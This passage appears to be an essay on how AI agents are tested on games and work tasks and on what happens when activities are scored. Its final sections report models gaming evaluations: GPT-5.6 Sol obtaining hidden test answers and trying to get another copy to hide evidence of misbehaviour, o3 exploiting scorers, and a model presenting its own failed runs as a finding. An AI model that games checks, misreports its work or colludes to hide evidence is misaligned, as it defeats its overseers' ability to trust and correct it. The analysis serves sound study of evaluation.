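By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores can be compared with Astra's 62.7% only if they also come from the Standard harness. Smaller models still scored far lower. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of static puzzles, but scored 2.55% on the games. Exploring an unfamiliar game evidently requires more than finding the rule in a finished example.

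These results show that AI systems can play games they have not practised, but they are weaker evidence about open-ended activity. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games make the same demands on an agent as real-world tasks, such as coping with novelty and ambiguity. After Astra's result, however, ARC Prize stressed that its games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and that it did not consider Astra a general intelligence equal to a human.

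The foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, but players discover a goal that a designer has already fixed. A player who works out that a level ends when two shapes match has learned a fact about the game. The holidaymakers, however, had to decide what a good holiday would be, with no hidden winning condition to find. Researchers know little about how people form their first ideas of the goal in games that hide it, because earlier records contain players' moves but not their thoughts. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) introduces a collection of recordings of people thinking aloud as they play.

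### Pokémon, NetHack and Minecraft

Commercial games are longer and richer than the ARC games, but far more familiar to language models, whose training data includes guides to them. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue after hundreds of hours of play. An independent engineer had built its harness, which gave the model data from the game's memory, a map of the places the model had visited, and helper programs for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. Newer models need much less support. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone, and according to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic reported the same of Claude Fable 5.

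GPT-5.6 Sol's success at Pokémon did not carry over to the ARC games, where it scored 7.8% on the Standard harness. Its knowledge of Pokémon probably explains part of the difference, and the handling of its memory explains another part. OpenAI gives a better example of play in a new game, a randomised daily challenge that the model won in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The model could still have known the first Slay the Spire, so the sequel may not have been unfamiliar.

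NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, generates a new dungeon each time and a character who dies stays dead, so a guide is less useful. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MiniHack, which lets researchers build small tests from NetHack's parts. A few lines of code can draw two rivers of lava, water or ice, place two random monsters and turn 5% of the floor into trees. In 2024, Davide Paglieri and colleagues had language models play the full game from written descriptions, and the best made less than 2% progress on average. Some models died from eating rotten food, although they correctly said it was dangerous when asked. This gap between knowing a fact and using it at the right moment is the problem of relevance that Dreyfus described. Those models were much weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so the result is poor evidence of what current models can do.

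Minecraft has no score to maximise in ordinary play, so researchers have to choose an aim. Voyager, a 2023 agent built on GPT-4, had a standing instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible. It proposed its own tasks, wrote programs to carry them out and saved the ones that worked. Instead of seeing the screen, it received data on nearby blocks and creatures through a programming interface, which also handled actions such as walking to a place. Voyager made diamond tools, and its developers measured its success mainly by the number of different items it obtained. The Generative Design in Minecraft Competition asks for programs that build believable settlements. Its organisers ask people to judge the entries, because counting items cannot show whether a settlement is believable.

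## Whether success on scored tasks carries over to real work

Sales quotes, legal advice and computer programs can be as hard to score as settlements in Minecraft. To train agents on such work by reinforcement learning, AI laboratories need thousands of tasks that a computer can restart and score, so they build environments from parts of people's jobs. Several groups have since measured how well agents do on tasks that include more of the job.

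### How a job becomes an environment

An environment made from work usually has four parts: a copy of the software, a starting state, a task text and a scorer, which is the program, rubric or judge that turns the agent's output into a mark. Zapier, which sells software for connecting office applications, describes a simple case in its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. Each task begins with a small simulated company that has customer records, emails, spreadsheets and support cases. The agent receives a request that an employee might get. The scorer then checks only the data in the company's systems and ignores the agent's written reply. The best model on the personnel tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 43%. In Markov decision process terms, the simulated software supplies the actions and their effects, the records are the state, and the scorer supplies the reward.

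Whoever builds such a task makes many decisions that a worker would otherwise make. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes an example from GDPval, an OpenAI test based on 44 occupations. An account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The agent receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and returns a spreadsheet.

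At work, an account manager would first have to notice the client's request and decide that it deserved a quote. In the scored task, the task's builder has already made that decision and picked out the relevant files, so the agent doesn't have to find the current price list among six old ones. The agent can search, calculate and write, but it can't ask the client whether the equipment is for one clinic or several. It submits its work once and gets no feedback. Experts then compare its spreadsheet with a professional's, and the score doesn't depend on whether the client buys anything or comes back.

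These decisions are sensible for a test, since nobody could compare two agents that had quoted for different clients. Someone had to make the same kind of decision about the trip to the airport before anyone could do the arithmetic.

### From a rubric to a reward

Much work produces results that no program can check, so builders write a list of requirements, called a rubric, and have a language model judge whether the output meets them. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* to train a model to write small interactive web applications.

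A request for a household budget planner leaves many choices open. Before the agent sees the request, a language model expands it and looks for choices that would lead to materially different applications. Where a choice would strongly affect the reward, the model settles it with a minimal default that a judge can test, such as resetting the budget each month. The agent receives the expanded request, and the rubric may contain only requirements that this request supports, so the agent doesn't lose marks for failing to guess a hidden criterion. However, the system has also decided what the user wants, which the couple planning a holiday had to work out for themselves.

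The rubric then lists separate items, such as what the page displays when it loads and what happens after a click. The reward R depends on how far the application gets:

- R = 0 if the output has the wrong format or the code contains errors
- R = 0.1 if the code passes those checks but would fail when run
- R = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P) otherwise

P is the sum of the penalties for unmet items, capped just below 1. Each penalty depends on how central the item is and how badly the application fails it. If an application misses a central item with a penalty of 0.3 and a minor one with a penalty of 0.05, P is 0.35 and the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.72. Someone had to set those penalties, and they determine how many minor faults are as bad as one serious fault.

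Training generates several applications for each request and reinforces those that score better than the rest of their group. If only a perfect application earned a reward, every application in most groups would fail, leaving the model nothing to learn from. Jin and colleagues compared this all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. Before reinforcement learning, their model passed 26.9% of a set of web application tasks. The all-or-nothing reward raised this to 27.0%, and the graded reward raised it to 33.0%. The pass rate reached 41.3% when the judge also identified the lines of code responsible for each failure, so that training could put more weight on those lines. In the tools category, however, the final model did worse than before, falling from 31.6% to 24.1%.

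The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn something from a rubric that a simple check could not test. It is weaker evidence that the applications were useful, because the judge inferred their behaviour from the code, and the final evaluation used benchmarks instead of people who needed the applications.

### Tests that reject good work and accept bad work

A program can score programming tasks by running tests, apparently without a judge. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 faults from open-source projects. For each fault, the agent receives a description and the project's code from before the repair, and passes if its own repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. But developers wrote many of these tests to accompany one particular repair.

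In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores, whereas the flawed tests would lower them. It stopped using the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro, but a later audit found that many tests there also rejected correct work or had other defects.

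Code can also pass the tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. In 2025 METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 programming tasks. The model's code passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to merge into the project, often because it lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would have refused about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. The agents were older models and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, so the result doesn't show how much passing code from the models of late 2026 would be refused.

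### Tests that include more of the job

GDPval gives the agent only the files it needs. APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work from the company Mercor, hides the relevant files among duplicates and unrelated projects. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses commissions that freelancers had already completed for clients. The research institute Epoch AI has tried to automate tasks its own staff do regularly.

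| Test | Average time for a person | Who or what judges | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Experts, against a professional's work | 74% as good or better (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | A language model, with a rubric | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Experts, against the freelancer's work | 15.8% as good or better (July 2026) |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Not stated | A rubric of staff standards | 65% of rubric items (October 2026) |

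The scores do not closely match how much of the job each test includes, because the tests also differ in subject and in what they count as success. Several generations of models have appeared since February, and GDPval was already the closest of the first three to its ceiling. Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on those three would mean that people spent less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, not that agents could replace whole professions.

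Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* excludes projects that need direct contact with clients, such as tutoring, and those whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. The remaining projects are mostly design, video, audio, architecture and similar work. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

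When the index appeared in late 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8%. Part of the rise may come from better conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little suitable software, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. Even so, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8, which worked under similar conditions but with a smaller budget.

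The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human graders with a language model. It calibrated this judge so that its average mark for four earlier agents matched the human average, then applied it to two new models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order. One of GPT-5.5's submissions contained an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that did not match it. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this, and current agents are poor at operating such software. A laboratory that trains models with a similar judge therefore risks rewarding work that only looks finished.

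Epoch's tasks include designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, yet a manager would have rejected or revised every result. These findings are compatible if an acceptable result must meet every requirement. If a task had ten independent requirements and an agent met each with probability 0.65, it would meet all ten about 1.3% of the time. At 0.95, it would meet all ten about 60% of the time, so a moderate improvement on single items could make many more results acceptable.

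The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Epoch later tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the staff standard. Epoch's choice of tasks makes such failures more likely, though. It dropped a simple chart-making task from the first test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and its staff now partly automate that work.

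### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a business includes more of what these tests leave out, because customers react and early mistakes affect later results. In 2025 the company Andon Labs built a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, ordering stock by email and setting prices. The agent is scored on its wealth at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200, compared with $844 for a human tester. However, some of the model's runs failed after it misunderstood a delivery.

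The same year, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and it lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes below cost, and it turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. In the simulation, a formula determined how much customers bought at each price, whereas the people in the office could bargain, joke and ask for things that vending machines don't stock. The business was more profitable in a second trial with newer models and better tools, but journalists at the Wall Street Journal got a similar machine to give away its stock.

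The real shops all used models from 2025, so their losses are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They are better evidence of the simulation's limits, because its designers had not anticipated what the shops' customers would try.

### Two research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closer to an open-ended task. They gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished research papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review what it wrote. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new tabular data no longer resembles the data a model can handle. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for experiments.

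The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in endless errors. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas, but they rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

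The problems began when the agents' first ideas failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them all within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents had a separate reviewing agent that repeatedly rejected their drafts. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

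The agents knew how they would be scored, because Kirgis and colleagues told them that reviewers would use a leading conference's review form. The form rates originality and significance, but it doesn't show which experiment would be original. Haugeland's distinction between specifying the legal moves and choosing among them also applies to the measure of success, since an agent may know how reviewers will judge its paper without knowing what to try next.

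Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an agent had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the team acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The instructions required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have encouraged the negative conclusions. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same faults, although that agent used more realistic data and spent its whole budget in just over two days. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic limits the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

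Other groups have had AI-written papers accepted after blind review, one at a workshop and another at a major conference. Kirgis and colleagues give this little weight because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. They also cite experiments in which two committees reviewed the same conference submissions. The results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. Their own method avoids both problems but relies on a single reviewer for each paper.

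### More code and a few more releases

Software developers now use agents every day, so economists can study their effects outside tests. According to MIT Sloan, developers say they can do in minutes what used to take a whole day. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

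Tools that complete code as the developer types increased the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that people can install) by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by a weak link. Each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. If C is the amount of code, H is the human effort of reviewing it, and both have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), then

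output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With C and H both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. Output can rise further only if people review more or agents take over some of the reviewing.

The final aim of releasing software is for someone to use it. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new applications generally rose from mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after release did not increase in any of the four. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and we cannot tell which from the data. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. It is observational, although the two groups of developers had similar trends before the tools arrived.

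### Large projects with little supervision

Agents have also completed long projects that nobody divided into small tasks for them. Kirgis and colleagues had earlier asked a similar agent, running the older Claude Opus 4.6, to build an iPhone app, and it built and released one by itself. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that sixteen copies of the same model, working in parallel, had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The work took about two weeks and cost nearly $20,000, and the resulting 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux operating system.

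Someone who thinks work can be formalised will see these projects as ordinary cases of Simon's ill-structured problems, which the agents broke into manageable pieces as they worked. On this view, the faults that Kirgis and colleagues found are weaknesses of particular models, and better models will have fewer of them. The Remote Labor Index supports this, since its best score rose sixfold in less than a year. So does *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on over 6,000 work tasks. It found that abilities were improving steadily across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. The small rise in releases also fits this view if people were too slow to review what the agents produced.

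A sceptic can answer that the compiler project had an unusually good scorer. Extensive tests for C compilers already existed, and the agents could compare their results with those of an existing compiler. Anthropic's engineer also put much of his effort into the tests and the surrounding software. The iPhone app task had a clear end point, the app's release, whatever users thought of it. Mertens and colleagues chose text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so their results don't cover the rest of each job. On this reading, the people in Demirer and colleagues' study were slow reviewers, but they also decided which software was worth releasing, and the agents had not taken over that decision.

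In the research experiment, the reviewing agents noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later criticised. If a model can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, a laboratory could train agents using the model's judgements as a reward, without anyone first defining good research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewing agents would have recognised a good one. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models. If some of those papers are good, the results would show whether AI reviewers can tell them from bad ones.

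Even a reliable judge could only assess work that someone had thought to request. The Remote Labor Index is a fixed set of 240 past commissions, so it would miss new kinds of requests. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that clients on the freelance marketplace Upwork are combining tasks in new ways, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that finding, but it is plausible that cheaper work changes what people ask for.

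## What happens to an activity when it is scored

AI laboratories that build environments out of jobs often start with work that somebody has already divided into parts a computer can record. A support case, such as those in Zapier's simulated company, has a customer, a category and a status because real support software requires staff to enter them. Philip Agre, one of Pengi's two programmers, argued in *Surveillance and capture* (1994) that computing systematically reorganises human activities so that computers can track them in real time. If he was right, a formal description can fit an activity because people have changed the activity to suit the description.

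### Reorganising work so that a computer can follow it

Agre contrasted capture with the surveillance model, which comes from people's experience of secret police and underlies the idea of "Big Brother". People have to change what they do for a capture system to work, whereas a spy wants them to carry on as usual. He described capture in terms of language because the system's designers define a set of units, like words, and a grammar for combining them.

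He divided the process into five stages, which a broadband company's telephone helpline can illustrate. In analysis, a consultant listens to calls and picks out their basic units, such as identifying the caller, diagnosing the fault, offering a remedy and closing the case. In articulation, she works out which sequences make sense. A diagnosis must come before a remedy, for example, and every call must end with one of twenty codes. In imposition, the company requires its staff to work this way. In instrumentation, it installs software that records each step and opens each new screen only after the worker has filled in the previous one. In elaboration, managers use the records to compare workers, plan shifts and set targets.

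Suppose a man rings about a bill he cannot understand, and the worker learns that his wife, who dealt with the bills, has just died. Before the new system, an experienced worker might have spent forty minutes with him and rung back the following week. She can still do so, but the system will record the first call as a billing enquiry that took far too long and the second as a call with no case attached, and after a few months of targets she may stop.

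A designer who wants to train an AI agent on this job will find the actions, the situations and the measure of success in the company's database. Haugeland's account of formal games suggests checking whether this description has a position for every situation that matters. The helpline now nearly passes that test, partly because the company has stopped counting the situations that did not fit. The claim that telephone support can be formalised may therefore be true only of the new job. The new job may be better in some ways, since callers with ordinary faults probably get more consistent help. But the fit may be only apparent, because workers under pressure can choose whichever code closes the case fastest.

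In *Changing Places*, Agre (2001) found a similar dependence in devices that respond to their surroundings. A device can use the room and the time to identify which conference talk its owner is attending, but only because the organisers have assigned talks to rooms. Theatres likewise have separate places for performing, watching and selling tickets. Mobile phones loosen this connection between place and activity. Someone in a theatre seat may be talking to an employer or a dentist's office, so the seat number no longer reveals what she is doing. Agre thought designing devices that did not rely on capture would involve difficult trade-offs.

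Language models have made some of the reorganisation unnecessary, because a model can summarise the widower's call from a recording without anyone choosing a code. But if the company still wants to rank its workers by their calls, it has to decide what makes one call better than another, and the workers will learn those criteria.

### When a step count decides the evening

Agre's workers might dislike the targets and keep their own idea of good service. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes people who adopt the measure as their own aim. A relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was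 clear and always present, and the opera had no similar number.

Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions: a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; their surroundings present a simplified version, often as a number; and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. Someone who wears a Fitbit for a few months, asks whether she feels better and takes it off if she doesn't has not undergone value capture, because her fuller idea of health still decides whether her step count is useful. Nguyen also describes a less obvious form, application capture, in which people's stated values stay the same. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth, yet judge every article she writes by its citations.

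Nguyen's objection to value capture rests on Millgram's account of how people learn what matters to them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He learned from his exhaustion and dread that this goal did not suit him. He then began to look for elegant climbs and to do them as delicately as he could, and he came home from climbing trips happy. People who adopt a measure unchanged give up this kind of adjustment, even if they chose the measure freely.

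Nguyen published a book on the subject, *The Score*, in 2026. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he similarly describes value capture as what happens when "the simplified version takes over". The book's subtitle, *How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*, implies that people can escape value capture.

### What the rankings did to law schools

Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the rankings of American law schools in the magazine US News and World Report. Their 2007 article *Rankings and Reactivity* uses these rankings to examine reactivity, the tendency of people to change their behaviour because someone is evaluating them. For their later book, *Engines of Anxiety*, they interviewed more than 200 admissions officers, deans and others, according to Higher Ed Dive.

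In Nguyen's retelling of the study, law schools had different missions before the rankings. Some concentrated on academic research, some on corporate law and some on serving poor communities nearby. Applicants visited schools, read about their missions and had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Most of these missions did not count toward a school's ranking. Schools that kept to their missions fell in the rankings and quickly lost donations and applicants, and most schools abandoned theirs.

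Law schools' admissions decisions closely followed the ranking formula. Applicants' scores on the law school admission test made up 12.5% of a school's rank and influenced its reputation with other schools, which counted for another 25%. Higher Ed Dive reports that schools came to value these scores above the rest of an application. As a result, they admitted fewer Black and Latino students and gave more financial aid to wealthier applicants who did not need it.

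Admissions figures from 1996 to 2003 support the interview findings. Rankings affected where applicants chose to go and whom the schools admitted, which in turn affected later rankings. A school could therefore drop a few places by chance, attract weaker applicants the next year and come to deserve its lower rank.

Value capture is not needed to explain the schools' behaviour, as Nguyen acknowledges. A dean who cared only about the local poor would still have had to respond once donors and applicants left. The students are his better example, because most of them seemed to care about the rank itself. But this evidence comes from online discussions, and people who discuss their applications online may be unusually interested in rank. Some may also have called a school "the best" because they knew that employers thought so.

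Another of Nguyen's cases separates the two explanations more clearly. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that the committee behind the index published it with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to rise in the ranking, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. They may have wanted prestige, but nobody was forcing them the way donors had forced the deans.

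### What measures are good for

Standard measures let strangers deal with one another. The historian Theodore Porter compares two old English units of land, the hide and the acre. A hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A king who wanted to reward soldiers equally would have done better to give each a hide than ten acres. But only local people could say how large a hide was, whereas any official could check an acre. School marks have an advantage similar to the acre's, because a student can use them to apply to a college where nobody knows her teachers.

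People who set their own targets face the same constraint. Nguyen joined colleagues in defending their university's humanities departments from budget cuts. They agreed to seek 5% more teaching posts and, over a longer period, a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to ask for more creative work, but successive committees could not have tracked it. He accepts that the benefits of shared targets outweigh the drawbacks for projects such as vaccination or cutting carbon emissions, and proposes that people use large-scale measures only for large-scale projects and set other values locally or for themselves.

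Measures can also expose favouritism. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a Florida school district that had relied on parents and teachers to suggest children for its gifted programme. When the district began to test every child, many more poor, Black and Hispanic children, whom teachers had unknowingly overlooked, qualified under the same standard. The law schools' reliance on test scores had the opposite effect, so a test does not guarantee fairness.

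Measures help people learn, much as they help agents. A climbing grade gives a beginner something to aim at before she can tell a graceful climb from a clumsy one, and a course mark may keep the music student in Callard's example listening until she hears more in the music. Nguyen grants that Fitbits seem to make people walk more.

None of these benefits requires anyone to treat the number as the aim. Nguyen doubts that better measures would make that safe, because institutions need measures that are rigid and the same for everyone, and such measures fit individuals poorly. This argument is weaker against the reward system that Silver and Sutton proposed, which would adjust its measures to each user's reports of satisfaction. But a user could still come to treat those measures as the aim if she stopped asking whether they served her.

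### A boat that went in circles

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

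CoinRun's agents learned the wrong goal from a reward that matched the designers' aim, whereas the boat agent learned what its faulty reward specified. The boat's reward had the same flaw as the points for progress in Abel and Ho's marathon example, since an agent could collect points indefinitely without getting nearer the finish. A designer who sees the boat circling can quickly correct the reward.

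### Three readings of one model

Language models can exploit a score in ways that are harder to detect. In June, METR (2026) reported on its attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts exploiting a fault in the test environment, or using a method that the task forbids, as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

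| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

After discarding the attempts, METR had no data on several long tasks that it particularly needed, which helps explain the very wide interval in the second row. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure. It believed, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

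The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the estimate grows more than twentyfold because of a decision about what counts as doing the task. Suits's definition of a game explains why somebody has to make that decision. A golfer who carries the ball to the hole and drops it in has achieved the goal, but not by permitted means. A scorer that checks only where the ball is would count this as a success. METR's scorers had the same limitation, so METR had to examine how the model reached its results. Any cheating it missed still counts as success, which would make even 11.3 hours too high. METR also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat.

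OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. According to METR, this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change the report's conclusions, but METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Whether a model can tell the score from the aim

On John and Shelley's holiday, as in the boat race, a measure that usually goes with an aim stopped doing so once it was pursued hard enough. But John and Shelley also wanted a holiday with a friend, and either of them could have remembered this when a dinner was cancelled and left the Fitbit at the hotel. The boat agent could not have given up points for the race, because only its designers wanted it to race. People do not always remember what they wanted, though. Nguyen has heard many say that they put on a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten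 that aim.

Language models differ from the boat agent because they have learned from human text what tests and races are for. They can often identify the aim of a task, but only sometimes act on it when told to. In 2025, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 ten times whether a plan that exploited a scorer was what the user intended, and it answered no each time. It still used such exploits in its own work, and on one task, instructions not to cheat made little difference. Later that year, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Strict instructions to stop and report the contradiction nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-5 on short problems but helped much less on larger ones.

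A model that describes the aim correctly but still pursues the score resembles Nguyen's academic, who believes in truth but counts citations. They are alike only in behaviour, because correctly stating what the user intends does not show that the model has that aim itself. The academic can also reflect on her habits and change them, whereas a model's behaviour comes largely from training that other people control.

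The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol supports the same conclusion. METR observed the model reasoning about the evaluation it was in. OpenAI also reported incidents to METR from its own use of the model, including attempts to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A model that tries to hide what it did probably recognises that someone would object, although it might have learned concealment without understanding the task's purpose. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

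METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. It would worry more about a future model with far fewer detected cases, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection instead of to stop cheating. The number of detected cases is also a score, and it could fall for either reason. METR says outsiders cannot tell which without deep access to a developer's internal systems.
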